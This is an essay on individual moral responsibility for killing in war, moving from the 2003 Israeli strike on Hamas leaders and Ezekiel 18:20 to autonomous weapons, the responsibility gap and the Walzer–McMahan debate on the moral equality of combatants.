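# Individual moral responsibility for killing in war, and why it resists being shared with machines

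## What does it mean for a person to be responsible for a killing in war?

Individual moral responsibility for killing in war is the principle that each person who takes part in a killing answers for their own part in it, even when a state ordered it and many people carried it out together. An old source is Ezekiel 18:20, in the Hebrew Bible, which Shlomo Brody, a writer on Jewish military ethics, quotes in the journal Sapir as "The person who sins — he alone shall die". The principle has always fit poorly with war, because nations fight collectively. Weapons that can pick their own targets now add another difficulty, because a weapon does not seem like the kind of thing that could feel guilt or owe anyone an explanation.

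A person is morally responsible for an act when other people can fairly ask them to answer for it, and can fairly blame or praise them for it. The everyday word "responsible" has a much broader meaning. A decision that Israel's leaders made in September 2003, which involved no autonomous weapons, helps to distinguish the word's different senses.

### The meeting in Gaza

On 6 September 2003, senior leaders of Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement behind many of the suicide bombings of those years, met in a three-storey house in Gaza City. They included the movement's founder, Sheikh Ahmed Yassin. Avi Dichter, who then headed the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, said in the JNS interview *The Palestinians are 100% responsible for Oslo failing* that he knew of no similar opportunity. According to Ynetnews, Moshe Yaalon, the army's chief of staff, later said the Israeli side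 knew a one-ton bomb would bring down the building and kill the leadership.

The bomb would also have killed civilians, perhaps dozens. Dichter was for dropping it. Brody reports that Dichter considered the strike proportionate because the civilian deaths would be extensive, but not excessive given who the targets were. Dichter's father was the only one of his family to survive the Holocaust, and the lesson Dichter drew was "I'm not going to let anyone kill a Jew just because he's a Jew."

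Yaalon opposed it. His mother, too, was her family's only survivor, and she had taught him that refusing to let others kill Jews also meant not killing others. He applied what he called the mirror test, which was whether he could look at himself in the mirror at the end of the day. He was also thinking about a recent failure. Fourteen months earlier, an Israeli aircraft had dropped a one-ton bomb on the house of Salah Shehada, Hamas's military chief. The bomb killed Shehada and, by Human Rights Watch's count at the time (2002), thirteen civilians, at least eight of them children.

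Ariel Sharon, the prime minister, called off the big bomb. By Brody's account, he did so at Yaalon's urging, out of concern about civilian casualties and the protests that would follow. Dichter says the army "got cold feet" and persuaded the defence minister, Shaul Mofaz, who persuaded Sharon, and that someone raised the prospect of commissions of inquiry with Sharon. Dichter then proposed a half-ton bomb. The air force's analysts still saw a risk to civilians, so the group settled on a quarter-ton bomb, enough to destroy the top floor, where intelligence officials believed the meeting would be.

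An F-16 dropped the bomb that afternoon, but the top floor was empty. According to Harel and Regular (2003), in *Hamas's Yassin Survives Gaza Strike*, the leaders were apparently meeting on the first floor, although Israel National News reported that they left the third floor moments before the blast. They fled, and Israel could have sent drones after their cars, but Mofaz ruled that out because, he said later, it was likely to hurt civilians. Macintyre (2003), in *Israel takes aim at Hamas but nothing can halt steady stream*, reported from Gaza that the bomb had injured twelve adults and five children, most of them slightly. The host had a broken leg, and glass had cut a nine-year-old boy who was drawing by the window in the house next door.

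### Four meanings of "responsible"

*Causal responsibility* for an event means only having helped to bring it about. In this sense, the bomb was responsible for the boy's cuts, and so were the pilot, whoever reported that the meeting was upstairs, and the host who had invited his guests to lunch. Nobody blames storms or faulty brakes, though they too can be causally responsible for deaths.

Failing to act can count as a cause too, so Sharon had no option that avoided contributing to later deaths. Dichter said that some of the men who escaped were still involved in terrorism years later. Tablet's *How Israel Missed Its Chance to Eliminate the Leadership of Hamas* argues more generally that Israelis die when their leaders hold back for fear of being called disproportionate. In *Lessons from the Fight against Terrorism*, a summary of remarks from December 2005 (Yaalon and Ross, 2005), Yaalon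 said that sparing terrorists out of concern for civilians often led to more attacks and more Israeli deaths. He accepted that consequence and still thought that some strikes should not be made.

*Role responsibility* consists of the duties that come with a position. Dichter had to stop attacks, Yaalon had to advise on the use of force and command it, and the two politicians had to decide. The duties of a single position can conflict. Major General Amos Yadlin, who led the team that wrote the Israeli army's principles for fighting terror, listed several such duties in the Jerusalem Center's *Ethical Dilemmas in Fighting Terrorism* (2004): the state must defend its own citizens, protect its soldiers, and look after people on the other side who are under its effective control. He added that a state that lets a terrorist go for fear of harming bystanders may be failing in its main duty. We can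 learn from people's roles who has to decide and whom to ask first when things go wrong, but not whether that person decided well. A minister may resign over a subordinate's mistake that no minister could have prevented, and people may respect the resignation without thinking the minister was at fault.

*Legal liability* means being subject to punishment, or to a duty to compensate, under law. It overlaps with moral responsibility, but either can exist without the other. A state could pay for the boy's treatment under a compensation scheme without anyone having done wrong, and a commander could order a lawful strike and be right to feel ashamed of it. Criminal law stays closer to morality than compensation law does. Oimann (2023) points out in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* that liability often presupposes moral responsibility, especially when a court is to punish someone.

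That leaves *moral responsibility* itself, the subject of the sections that follow. A person who is morally responsible for a killing must answer for it, but is not necessarily guilty of wrongdoing. Suppose that Sharon had sided with Dichter, that the one-ton bomb had killed thirty civilians along with the leaders of Hamas, and that Dichter was right about proportionality. Sharon would then have been morally responsible for thirty deaths that he was justified in causing. He would have had to answer for them, and he would have had a good answer.

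### Control, knowledge and moral agency

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who thought that force and ignorance could excuse.

Control comes in degrees. Sharon had a great deal of it, and he refused one bomb and approved another. The pilot could have refused to fly, presumably with some damage to his career, but he had no say in which house the planners chose or in what they believed about its floors. So it is natural to hold both men responsible, but for somewhat different things, the pilot for carrying out an order he had reason to think lawful and Sharon for deciding to strike at all.

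Most real disputes are about knowledge, and the 2002 bombing of Shehada's house shows why. Yaalon's defence, in The Jerusalem Post's *We wouldn't have killed Shehadeh with different intel*, was that the planners did not know civilians slept in the building next door and would not have authorised the strike if they had. An Israeli inquiry also blamed the deaths on faulty intelligence, which had led planners to underemphasise the danger to civilians. Joe Stork of Human Rights Watch had said within a day or so of the bombing that the deaths were "absolutely foreseeable" in such a crowded area.

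These two positions are less opposed than they look, because one is about what the planners knew and the other is about what they ought to have known. Ignorance excuses people only if they were not at fault for being ignorant, and the early reporting does not support that excuse here. Los Angeles Times' *Israel Opens Probes on Gaza Strike Amid Trading of Blame* cited an Israeli television report that the aerial photographs the planners had used showed shacks and other homes beside or very close to the target. The one-ton bomb hit a residential street in the middle of the night, and it is hard to see how anyone with those photographs could have been surprised by the result.

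The politicians had a better excuse, if the reports were right. According to Israeli radio, cited by the Los Angeles Times (2002), nobody had told Sharon or his defence minister, Binyamin Ben-Eliezer, that such heavy civilian casualties were possible. Even then, it would matter whether they had asked. The army and the Shin Bet each blamed the other for the bad intelligence. When the relevant knowledge is divided among many people, each of them can plead ignorance of the parts they didn't have.

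Whoever answers for a killing must also be a *moral agent*, a being that can understand moral reasons and act on them. People seldom state this requirement because adults so obviously meet it. A guard dog that bites a visitor controls its jaws and in some sense knows that it is biting. We may chain the dog or speak to its owner, but we do not ask the dog to justify itself, because it cannot grasp that the visitor's pain was a reason to stop. Nobody needed to raise the point about Sharon, Yaalon, Dichter and Mofaz. Whatever one thinks of their conclusions, the record of their argument shows all four treating a stranger's life as a reason to be weighed.

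### What the weight consists of

People speak of "bearing the weight" of a killing, and the metaphor can be unpacked into fairly ordinary things.

Above all, a responsible person owes others reasons for what they did. This part of moral responsibility is called *answerability*. The people owed an explanation include the injured and the relatives of the dead, as well as superiors and voters. Mofaz met this obligation when he explained why he had let the cars go. Yaalon and Dichter met it when they publicly defended opposite conclusions years later, in their own names.

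If the reasons are bad, the person becomes open to blame, and in serious cases to punishment. Blame includes the resentment of those the act has harmed, as well as a negative judgment of the act. The boy's mother told Macintyre that she had been neutral before the bombing and was now very angry. She had someone to be angry at, because people had chosen to bomb the house next to hers and she could name at least one of them.

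Guilt is the same judgment applied to oneself. Yaalon's mirror test is a way to anticipate guilt before acting, and it works only for someone who expects to face themselves in the mirror afterwards. The 2005 summary lists the test with two others, whether the policy meets the standards of one's own society and whether it meets internationally recognised standards. A government could delegate those two to its lawyers and pollsters, but nobody can take the mirror test for someone else.

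Finally, a person responsible for a killing has a duty to make amends by apologising, paying for the broken windows and changing the procedure that put the meeting on the wrong floor. Others can do some of this, such as a treasury paying for the damage. But an apology from someone who had no hand in the act is weaker, and most people who receive one can tell.

### Who chooses the target?

In 2003 people made all the choices. They chose the house, the floor, the size of the bomb and the hour, and they decided not to chase the cars. A drone operator who selects a target on a screen and fires at it from far away has chosen that target as surely as a soldier with a rifle.

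Suppose a program had sifted the intercepted calls and aerial photographs, put this house at the top of a list, marked the third floor and estimated the civilian deaths for each size of bomb, so that Sharon only had to say yes or no. Such a program is a *decision-support system*, software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the order to attack to a person. The official American wording that Oimann quotes is similar. It counts a weapon as only semi-autonomous if it alerts human operators to potential targets or ranks selected ones, provided a human keeps control over the decision to select them. Brody welcomes this kind of help and thinks software could find the right targets and count the bystanders better than a hurried staff can.

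An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition, but Oimann finds that most participants in the debate use something close to this one. A weapon that needs a person's approval to attack can differ only slightly from one that does not. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, can detect, track and target a person up to three kilometres away. It could in theory fire automatically, but its maker says that every customer requires an operator to type a password first, so a person approves each attack. Without that step, the same turret would be an autonomous weapon. Autonomous weapons may already have attacked people. A United Nations panel reported that Kargu-2 drones in Libya may have hunted down retreating soldiers with no data link to an operator.

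Some systems are borderline cases because a human supervises them and could in principle step in. Oimann classes Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets, as supervised. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classes it as fully autonomous because no human can monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed. The entry's classification is more convincing, at least for questions of responsibility. A commander can always switch off a sentry gun, but nobody has control over a shot if the gun picks its target and fires before anyone could reach the switch.

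Brody asks readers to imagine an autonomous drone system making the 2003 decision. The system would estimate the chance of success, the civilian deaths and the public outrage, then fire or hold fire. He thinks using such a system would be a moral mistake even if it chose as well as people do, because nobody would have reckoned with the choice. Others think the commander who switched it on would be responsible, much as for any other weapon. Still others think there might be a *responsibility gap*, where a harm calls for someone to be responsible but nobody can fairly be held responsible.

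Suppose the system fires, and this time the house collapses on the families inside. The commander who activated the system did not choose the house and may not have known it existed. The engineers had never heard of the people in it. The drone did choose the house, in whatever sense a drone can choose, but it cannot reflect on what it did. That leaves open who is responsible for the deaths, and the neighbours still want to know why they happened.

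## What does Ezekiel 18:20 say about individual responsibility?

Ezekiel was a priest from Judah whom King Nebuchadnezzar of Babylon deported in 597 BCE, along with many of the kingdom's leading families. He prophesied to his fellow exiles, and *The Role of Repentance in the Book of Ezekiel* (Strine, 2012) places chapter 18 in the years before Jerusalem fell in 587. Verse 20 gives Ezekiel's answer to whether God punishes children for what their parents did. He was not discussing soldiers, so anyone who applies the verse to modern war has to add a good deal to it.

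### The sour grapes

The argument starts from a proverb people were quoting at the time, which Posen Library's *Individual Responsibility and Recompense* translates as "Parents eat sour grapes and their children's teeth are blunted". Scholars disagree about whether the people quoting it were exiles or had stayed behind in Judah, but they clearly meant that they were suffering for the sins of an earlier generation.

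This complaint had some basis. The second book of Kings blames the disaster on the sins of King Manasseh, who had died decades earlier, and Lamentations 5:7 says that the fathers sinned and are gone, and that their children bear the guilt. Working Preacher's *Commentary on Ezekiel 18:1-4, 25-32* (2014) faults the exiles for using the proverb to cast themselves as innocent victims, when Nebuchadnezzar had selected for deportation the people responsible for the latest rebellion. The commentary compares them to King David, who arranged for his soldier Uriah to die at the front and then sent word that "the sword devours now one, then another", as if the death were just an ordinary result of war.

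Ezekiel replies with three cases in the style of a law code. A righteous man keeps away from idols and other men's wives, robs nobody and returns a debtor's pledge, and he lives. His son is violent, sheds blood and does what his father refused to do. The son dies, and his father's goodness does not help him. The grandson sees all this and does not imitate it, and he lives despite his father's sins. The audience objects by asking why the son should not suffer for the father's guilt. Paul Joyce, a biblical scholar whom Strine quotes, explains this seemingly odd objection by noting that the exiles saw themselves as the righteous sons of wicked fathers, and so took their own suffering as proof that Ezekiel was wrong.

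Ezekiel 18:20 says that the person who sins will die, and that "the son shall not bear the iniquity of the father with him", in the older English version that Hebrew Bible Study prints beside the Hebrew. Nor will a father bear his son's guilt. "Bear" translates a Hebrew verb that also means to lift or carry, so the idea of guilt as a weight that someone carries is already in the original.

Ezekiel then applies the same reasoning within a single life. A wicked man who turns from his sins will live, and a righteous man who turns to wickedness will die. The chapter ends with an appeal to the exiles to repent and get themselves a new heart. Ezekiel tells people the guilt is their own partly to persuade them that they can do something about it.

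### Moses, Amaziah and the Talmud

Biblical passages differ on whether children should be punished for their parents' guilt. In Exodus 20:5, in the Ten Commandments, God visits the guilt of fathers on their children to the third and fourth generation of those who hate him. Duke (2015), in *Visiting the Guilt of the Fathers on the Children*, lists three more passages with the same formula. Yet Deuteronomy 24:16 forbids anyone to execute parents for their children's crimes or children for their parents'. In 2 Kings 14:6, in a story set about two centuries before Ezekiel, King Amaziah of Judah executes his father's assassins but spares their children, and the narrator cites this law of Moses as the reason.

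One traditional way to reconcile these passages is to apply Deuteronomy to human courts and Exodus to divine justice. The Lookstein Center's *Visiting the Iniquity of the Fathers Upon the Children* lists this solution and two others. One of the others is from the sixteenth-century commentator Sforno, who read Deuteronomy as a warning to kings not to kill their enemies' children. Even if one of these readings of Deuteronomy is right, the verse in Exodus remains a problem. The medieval philosopher Gersonides (Ralbag) asked how God could punish children who had no part in the sin.

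In an essay on the Rabbi Sacks Legacy site, Jonathan Sacks, a former British chief rabbi, reads both Ezekiel and Jeremiah as holding God to the rule that already bound judges. Jeremiah 31:29-30 has the same proverb about grapes, and promises that in days to come people will stop repeating it and each will die for their own sin. But Jeremiah does not seem to have considered the matter settled, because in the next chapter, as The Gospel Coalition points out, he praises God for repaying the guilt of fathers to their children.

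The rabbis of the Talmud noticed the conflict. In tractate Makkot 24a (available in Hebrew and English on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts), Rabbi Yosei bar Hanina says that Moses issued four decrees against Israel and that four prophets revoked them. One decree was that God visits the sins of fathers on their sons, and Ezekiel revoked it. The rabbi quotes Exodus 34:7 for the decree and the end of Ezekiel 18:4, which the opening of verse 20 repeats, for its revocation. According to the Jewish Theological Seminary's *Guilt of the Parents*, the sages believed the revocation had been in force since Ezekiel's day rather than awaiting a messianic future. Elsewhere in the Talmud, they avoided the conflict by saying that children suffer for their parents' sins only when they commit the same sins themselves, so that in effect they suffer for their own.

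### Individuals or generations?

Readers have long treated Ezekiel 18 as the beginning of individualism in biblical religion. *The Religion of the Individual*, a chapter of an older commentary in the CCEL online library, says Ezekiel taught that each person is independently responsible before God. The commentator also admits that two chapters earlier Ezekiel had treated the nation as a single moral unit, punished for the accumulated guilt of past generations, and that Ezekiel never reconciled the two ideas. A more recent essay, *Punishing Children for the Sins of Their Parents*, likewise describes Ezekiel's philosophy of punishment as individualist, though with precedents in Deuteronomy.

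Many specialists now doubt this. According to Strine, Joyce reads the chapter as being about generations, which the three men in Ezekiel's example represent. The exile had fallen on a whole community, and on this reading Ezekiel was explaining that the community was suffering for its own sins. Thomas Renz, whom Strine also quotes, thinks Ezekiel meant to divide the nation into one community that would perish and another that God would transform, not into individuals.

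Gordon Matties rejects the view that Ezekiel discovered individual responsibility, but for a different reason. According to Lind's (1992) review of his book *Ezekiel 18 and the Rhetoric of Moral Discourse*, Matties holds that Israel's religion included both collective and individual responsibility from its beginnings, so Ezekiel had no breakthrough to make. Ezekiel aimed instead to form "a community of character", and a community forms itself through the deliberate acts of its members. Matties also observes that Israelite law required justice of every person rather than leaving it to officials.

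In *Corporate Responsibility in the Hebrew Bible*, Joel Kaminsky asks whether texts like Ezekiel 18 rule out every form of collective divine punishment. He thinks biblical ideas about the community could help those who want to balance modern individualism. The evidence that individual responsibility was a late discovery is also partly circular, since scholars have sometimes dated passages late because they are about the individual.

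Joyce is persuasive about what Ezekiel was trying to prove, but Ezekiel's argument depends on a principle about individuals. The case of the grandson would convince nobody who thought guilt could pass from one person to another, and the verses on repentance, taken at face value, describe one person changing how he lives. So Ezekiel seems to have taken a rule about individuals, which Deuteronomy had already laid down for the courts, and used it to tell a generation that it had itself to blame.

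Ezekiel did not think that the innocent always escape. In Ezekiel 21:3, God announces that he will cut off both the righteous and the wicked from the land. *The Soul That Sins*, a Yeshivat Har Etzion lecture on chapter 18, tries to accommodate both chapters by distinguishing the nation's fate, which was already decided, from each person's, which was still open. That helps explain chapter 18, but it is hard to reconcile with chapter 21, where the righteous die too.

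The dispute over whether Ezekiel was speaking about individuals or only about generations matters for war. If he meant only generations, a person could consistently accept the whole chapter and still blame every living citizen of a country for what its army is doing today.

### The watchman

A person can also be guilty of a death without having killed anybody. In chapter 33, Ezekiel describes a city that posts a lookout in wartime. If the lookout sees the sword coming and fails to blow the horn, he answers for those who die. God then appoints Ezekiel as Israel's lookout. If he does not warn the wicked, they will die for their own sins, "but their blood I will require at your hand" (Biblia, *Ezekiel 33:7–20*). If he warns them and they ignore him, he has saved his own life.

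This is consistent with verse 20, because the watchman answers for his own silence. The wicked man's guilt does not pass to the watchman or diminish, so both men answer for the same death, but for different wrongs.

Ezekiel also holds the watchman guilty only if he has the post, knows of the danger and is able to give the alarm, and does not make him responsible for whether anyone listens. Much the same conditions of role, knowledge and control apply to people in a modern chain of command. Suppose that before the bombing of Salah Shehada's house in 2002 an intelligence analyst had noticed the neighbouring homes in the aerial photographs and kept quiet. He would have been like the watchman who did not blow the horn, even though he neither chose the target nor dropped the bomb. The people asleep next door had also done less to deserve their deaths than the wicked in Ezekiel's example.

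### Does someone have to answer for every killing?

According to Ezekiel 18:20, nobody bears guilt for a sin that someone else committed. This is compatible with there being deaths for which nobody is guilty. The verse therefore does not support the view that someone must answer for every killing in war, which people who worry about autonomous weapons often hold. Similarly, a law that children do not inherit their parents' debts leaves some creditors unpaid who could otherwise have collected from the heirs.

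The same principle applies to killing. Suppose an autonomous drone kills the families in a house, and nobody who built it, bought it or switched it on was at fault. If the commander also did nothing wrong, Ezekiel's principle rules out blaming him, because he would be carrying guilt for what another did. This rules out the easiest way to fill the responsibility gap. The example of the watchman doesn't justify blaming the commander either, since the watchman answers only for his own failure.

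To get from Ezekiel to the claim about killing in war, one needs an argument something like this:

1. A person can bear responsibility only for their own acts and omissions.
2. People may kill in war only if someone can bear responsibility for each killing.
3. Only a moral agent can bear responsibility for a killing.
4. A machine is not a moral agent.
5. Therefore, people may kill in war only if, for each killing, there is a human being who can bear responsibility for it because of something they themselves did or failed to do.

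Ezekiel supplies only the first premise of the argument. He had no reason to consider the third and fourth, which concern what machines are and what responsibility requires. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which needs its own defence.

Genesis 9:6 comes closer than Ezekiel 18:20 to requiring that someone answer for every killing. It says that whoever sheds human blood shall have his own blood shed by human hands, because God made human beings in his image. A killing therefore calls for a response in a way that a death by lightning does not. But the verse is about what should happen to a killer, and it assumes that there is one.

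Deuteronomy 21 contains a more instructive case. Someone finds a body in open country and nobody knows who the killer is. The elders of the nearest town must break a heifer's neck beside a stream, wash their hands and declare that they did not shed this blood. One could cite this in favour of the second premise, because the town may not simply bury the body and carry on. One could equally cite it against the premise, because the elders find a way to respond to the killing without anyone pretending to be guilty of it. (There is still a killer somewhere, of course, which may not be true when a machine has chosen the target.)

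The argument also depends on what "bear responsibility" means. If it means bearing guilt, the second premise is too strong, because it would forbid every justified killing, for which nobody is guilty of wrongdoing. The premise is far more plausible if it requires only answerability, meaning that someone owes others an explanation. But Ezekiel was talking about sin and death, so a defender of the argument would have to show that answerability, like guilt, stays with the person who acted. This is less obvious, since governments often explain what their predecessors did. Whether such an explanation is enough, or whether it has to come from someone who made the decision, is a question about handing responsibility to others, on which the rabbis had their own rules.

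### Brody's nine values

Shlomo Brody does not try to get all of this out of one verse. Brody (2024), in *Ethics of Our Fighters*, sets out a framework for Jewish military ethics that contains several values, and in Sapir he lists nine:

1. The dignity of every human being, friend or enemy, for which he cites Genesis 9:6.
2. The wrong of shedding blood illicitly.
3. Individual responsibility, with Ezekiel 18:20 as the source.
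4. The vision of a world without war.
5. War in pursuit of justice, which includes self-defence, settling the homeland and ridding the world of evil.
6. The collective nature of war.
7. Partiality towards one's own nation.
8. Courage in battle.
9. The honour of God and of the nation.

In this list, Brody turns Ezekiel's principle into one consideration among several, which the others can outweigh. He writes that individuals bear "primary responsibility" for their actions and should "ideally" bear it entirely alone. In Ezekiel's chapter the rule is absolute, and God swears to it by his own life.

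Brody takes the name of his method, "pluralistic casuistry", from his late father, the philosopher Baruch Brody. Casuistry means reasoning from case to case, and the method is pluralistic because no value always comes first. A leader has to consider all nine values and decide which matter most in the situation. Brody contrasts such a leader with the ultra-nationalist, who cares only about victory, and the international lawyer, who in his view puts human rights above everything else. He acknowledges that some ethicists weigh the values against each other, while others doubt that anyone can measure them and instead deliberate hard before making a judgement.

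The meeting of the Hamas leaders in September 2003 shows how Brody's method can go against individual responsibility. Brody thinks four of the values were at stake in the argument between Yaalon and Dichter: dignity, individual responsibility, national partiality and national honour. A child in the house next door had done nothing, and if individual responsibility always came first, it would be hard to justify any bomb likely to kill him. Brody leaves the question open in Sapir but takes a side in the book. Rocker reports in The Jewish Chronicle that Brody considers it a moral error not to have used the heavier weapon. Brody followed his own method in reaching that conclusion, though one can disagree with it.

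Brody's case against autonomous weapons doesn't rest on Ezekiel either. He thinks the question of legal liability can be solved, and suggests that people could agree to hold the last human decision-maker responsible. If that person were blameless, punishing them under such an agreement would be hard to reconcile with verse 20. But he thinks nobody can fix the loss of *moral accounting*, his term for justifying a decision before and after the act and learning from it. That concern is much closer to the second premise above than to anything in Ezekiel 18.

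He also argues that because the values have no fixed ranking, no algorithm can reliably find the right answer in every situation. This is less convincing. Pluralism rules out a program that always puts the same value first, but a program could weight the values differently in different cases, as people do. His better point is that the machine could not defend its choice to anyone afterwards.

The sharpest conflict in the list is between individual responsibility and the collective nature of war. Brody says that war creates a communal identity and a communal responsibility, and that it requires a willingness to kill members of the enemy nation. In support, he cites Deuteronomy 7:2, in which Moses orders the Israelites to doom the peoples of Canaan to destruction, with no exception for their children. Brody does not want to punish people for belonging to the wrong nation, and he titles one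 section of his book "Shared Fate, Not Collective Punishment". But under Moses's order, Canaanite children would suffer for what their parents did, as in the proverb about sour grapes.

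## How can one soldier be responsible when war is fought by nations?

Philosophers who do not start from the Bible also disagree about two of Brody's nine values, individual responsibility and the collective nature of war. A private in an invading army did not start the war and could not have stopped it, but he shoots a border guard who had done nothing to him. Either the private wrongs the guard, or belonging to an army gives him permission to kill that he would not have at home.

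The traditional view is that soldiers on both sides have the same right to fight, whether or not their country's cause is just, and that each is responsible only for how he fights. Philosophers call this view the *moral equality of combatants*.

### The soldier as an instrument of the state

The American philosopher Michael Walzer gave the view its best-known modern statement in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), excerpted in The Open University's *The moral equality of combatants*. Walzer notes that men in the trenches hate the enemy, sometimes enough to kill prisoners, but their letters and memoirs also describe the soldiers opposite as "poor sods, just like me", trapped in a war they didn't make. He thinks the second attitude is the accurate one. In his view, war is a relation between states, which use soldiers as their "human instruments", so an unjust war is not the soldiers' crime.

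Soldiers still have to follow rules. They may try to kill each other, but they may not cut the throats of the wounded or shoot men who are surrendering. Walzer's example is the German general Erwin Rommel, who fought for Hitler but, in Walzer's telling, burned Hitler's 1942 order to kill enemy commandos even if they surrendered.

It is less clear why a soldier on the aggressor's side should have a right to kill, rather than just an excuse. His lack of freedom does not show that he has this right. If someone forces a man at gunpoint to shoot a passer-by, we may forgive the man, but the passer-by has still been wronged. Walzer also argues from the danger soldiers pose. As The Open University explains it, soldiers are "dangerous men", and you may kill a person because he threatens you, even through no decision or fault of his own. By this argument, soldiers on both sides may shoot because they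 threaten each other.

In *The Difference Uniforms Make*, the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz (2004) looks for the permission in politics instead. Two of his three opening stories set out the puzzle. In one, a pair of robbers recruit a friend to wait outside a liquor store in his car. The owner's wife shoots one of the robbers dead, and a court convicts the driver of murder. In the other, a sergeant in an invading army shoots the guards at a refinery. His captors may hold him until the fighting ends, but the Geneva Conventions forbid them to punish him for the killings. Joining a group makes the driver guilty of a killing he did not commit but protects the sergeant from punishment for killings he did commit.

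In *Collectivist Defenses of the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Jeff McMahan (2007) quotes the published version of the paper, where Kutz explains the difference. Only members of a political group can claim the sergeant's privilege, and the group must have internal order, aim to create or restore a political arrangement, and have a reasonable prospect of succeeding. Kutz thinks that when people join their wills together in politics, the standing of their individual actions changes. His claim is more modest than Walzer's, because he accepts that a soldier who kills in an unjust war morally wrongs the people he kills. The soldier's permission is political, and he has it only as a member of one group fighting another.

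Noam Zohar argued in 1993 that individual self-defence cannot account for war. According to McMahan, Zohar believes that nobody may kill a morally innocent person, even in self-defence. On that view, if soldiers met only as individuals, even a country under attack could hardly fight, because many enemy soldiers are morally innocent. Luban's *War Crimes* points out that soldiers' violence also goes far beyond what the law allows civilians in self-defence. *Self-Defense and the Obligations to Kill and to Die* (2004) raises a "conscription paradox": if a state's right to make war comes from its citizens' right to defend themselves, it is hard to explain how the state can order those citizens to die.

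Zohar argues that a soldier has a collective identity as well as an individual one. An innocent conscript in the aggressor's army is a legitimate target because he fights as the agent of a guilty nation, though one might object that he is dying for someone else's sin. But this reasoning does not make soldiers on opposing sides morally equal. A soldier who defends his country is innocent both as an individual and as his nation's agent, so the invaders may not kill him. One can therefore agree that nations fight wars and still think that an invading soldier wrongs the defenders he kills.

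### McMahan's argument

McMahan thinks killing in war has to meet the same moral standards as killing anywhere else. His central idea is *liability to attack*. A person is liable to attack if he has lost his right not to be attacked because of what he has done, so that attacking him does not wrong him. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, a long review of McMahan's book *Killing in War*, sets out the theory in detail. In outline, the argument is:

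1. Everyone has a right not to be killed, and the outbreak of war does not remove it.
2. A person loses this right by being morally responsible for an unjustified threat to someone else.
3. Soldiers who resist an unjust attack pose a threat, but a justified one, so they keep the right.
4. Soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are morally responsible for an unjustified threat, so they lose it.
5. Therefore soldiers on the just side may kill their opponents, and soldiers on the unjust side do wrong when they kill theirs.

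McMahan rejects the third step of Walzer's argument, that being dangerous to others is enough to make a person liable to attack. A householder who raises a cricket bat against a burglar is dangerous to the burglar, but nobody thinks this gives the burglar a right to hit him.

The theory requires only a little responsibility. A person must be able to control himself and choose rationally, and must have made a voluntary choice that foreseeably contributed to the threat. Lazar illustrates this with a gunsmith who legally sells a weapon to a man who then attacks his former boss with it. The gunsmith is not to blame, but she bears some responsibility for the attack, because she chose to sell guns and knew that people sometimes misuse them.

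How responsible a person is affects what others may do to him. Suppose a thief is trying to steal a precious vase. If he is fully to blame, the owner may break a bottle over his head, which is certain to stop him. If he is barely responsible, she should kick his shins and accept that this may fail, or tackle him and accept some bruises.

McMahan thinks that most soldiers who fight in unjust wars act wrongly, but he does not consider them criminals. In his view, most have excuses, sometimes complete ones, and many deserve no punishment. He would also keep the present law, which treats soldiers on both sides alike, because nobody can reliably tell the just from the unjust during a war.

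McMahan is harder on Kutz, whom he accuses of "moral alchemy". If it is wrong for me to kill you, it is hard to see how my friends and I could acquire a right to do it by setting up a chain of command and adopting a political goal, such as ridding a country of an ethnic group. McMahan adds that if political groups are not special in this way, we should judge soldiers as we judge the getaway driver, since nobody wants to judge the driver as leniently as we judge soldiers. This seems right about moral permission. But the two disagree less than "alchemy" suggests, because Kutz already concedes that the soldier wrongs his victims, and McMahan would leave most such soldiers unpunished.

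Daniel Zupan defends obedience differently, arguing that a community can't act together unless its members give up some of their private judgement, above all about war. McMahan replies that any organisation that makes decisions together can bind its members, but nobody thinks they must carry out a decision to do something seriously wrong. Zupan and Kutz both accept something like this when the soldier knows, or it is clear, that the war is unjust. Their arguments rely on the fact that soldiers are usually unsure whether their war is just.

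The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued in the sixteenth century that a soldier who doubts whether a war is just should obey, since refusing risks betraying his country to the enemy. McMahan thinks doubt is a reason to refuse. One soldier's refusal will almost never lose a war, but if he fights and the war is unjust, he will kill innocent people himself. Most of us think the reason not to kill innocent people is stronger than the reason to stop others from killing them.

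McMahan also argues from history that a soldier with finely balanced evidence should suspect that his side is unjust. Most theorists think that both sides in a war can be unjust but cannot both be just. If they are right, unjust sides have outnumbered just ones. This argument is based on the number of sides rather than the number of soldiers, and some countries have better records than others, as McMahan allows in the case of Switzerland. Even so, it is a good reason to doubt that an uncertain soldier should always obey.

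### Lazar's dilemma

Seth Lazar is persuaded by McMahan's case against the moral equality of combatants but objects to the view McMahan puts in its place. That view depends on how much responsibility a person must have before he becomes liable to attack, and Lazar argues that no threshold gives acceptable results.

If the threshold is high, many soldiers on the unjust side will fall below it. A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of over 5,500 but only sixty to eighty aircraft, so most of the crew never attack anyone. The American general S.L.A. Marshall claimed that only 15 to 25 per cent of Allied soldiers in the Second World War who could have fired their weapons did so, though critics have questioned his methods. Many soldiers also have good excuses. Governments hide the relevant facts and spread propaganda, and even experts disagree about when a war is just, so we can't expect much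 of a nineteen-year-old's judgment on the question. Iraqi conscripts in both Gulf Wars faced the death penalty for desertion.

Soldiers on the just side cannot tell which of their enemies have such excuses, especially pilots and gunners, who aim at coordinates. If soldiers may kill only enemies who are responsible enough, they can't fight at all, and the theory becomes a form of pacifism in practice.

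If the threshold is low enough to include the conscripts and the carrier's cooks, it will also include a great many civilians, because they pay taxes, vote and lend the war legitimacy. Lazar mentions a maths teacher whose former pupil needs the skill as a gunner, and a mother who brings up a strong son. In a democracy almost every adult contributes something to what the government does, so the side with the just cause would then be permitted to attack nearly everyone in the enemy country except the children.

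Lazar thinks Walzer's theory has a problem too. In his summary of the article, he says that Walzer needed an implausible account of the right to life to reach plausible conclusions.

### McMahan's answer

In *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, McMahan (2011) defends the middle position that most soldiers on the unjust side are liable to attack and most civilians are not. He argues that liability depends on more than whether a person meets a single threshold of responsibility. It also depends on how great and probable the harm is, how much the person contributes to it, whether he does so intentionally, whether others are more responsible, and how far harming him would reduce the danger.

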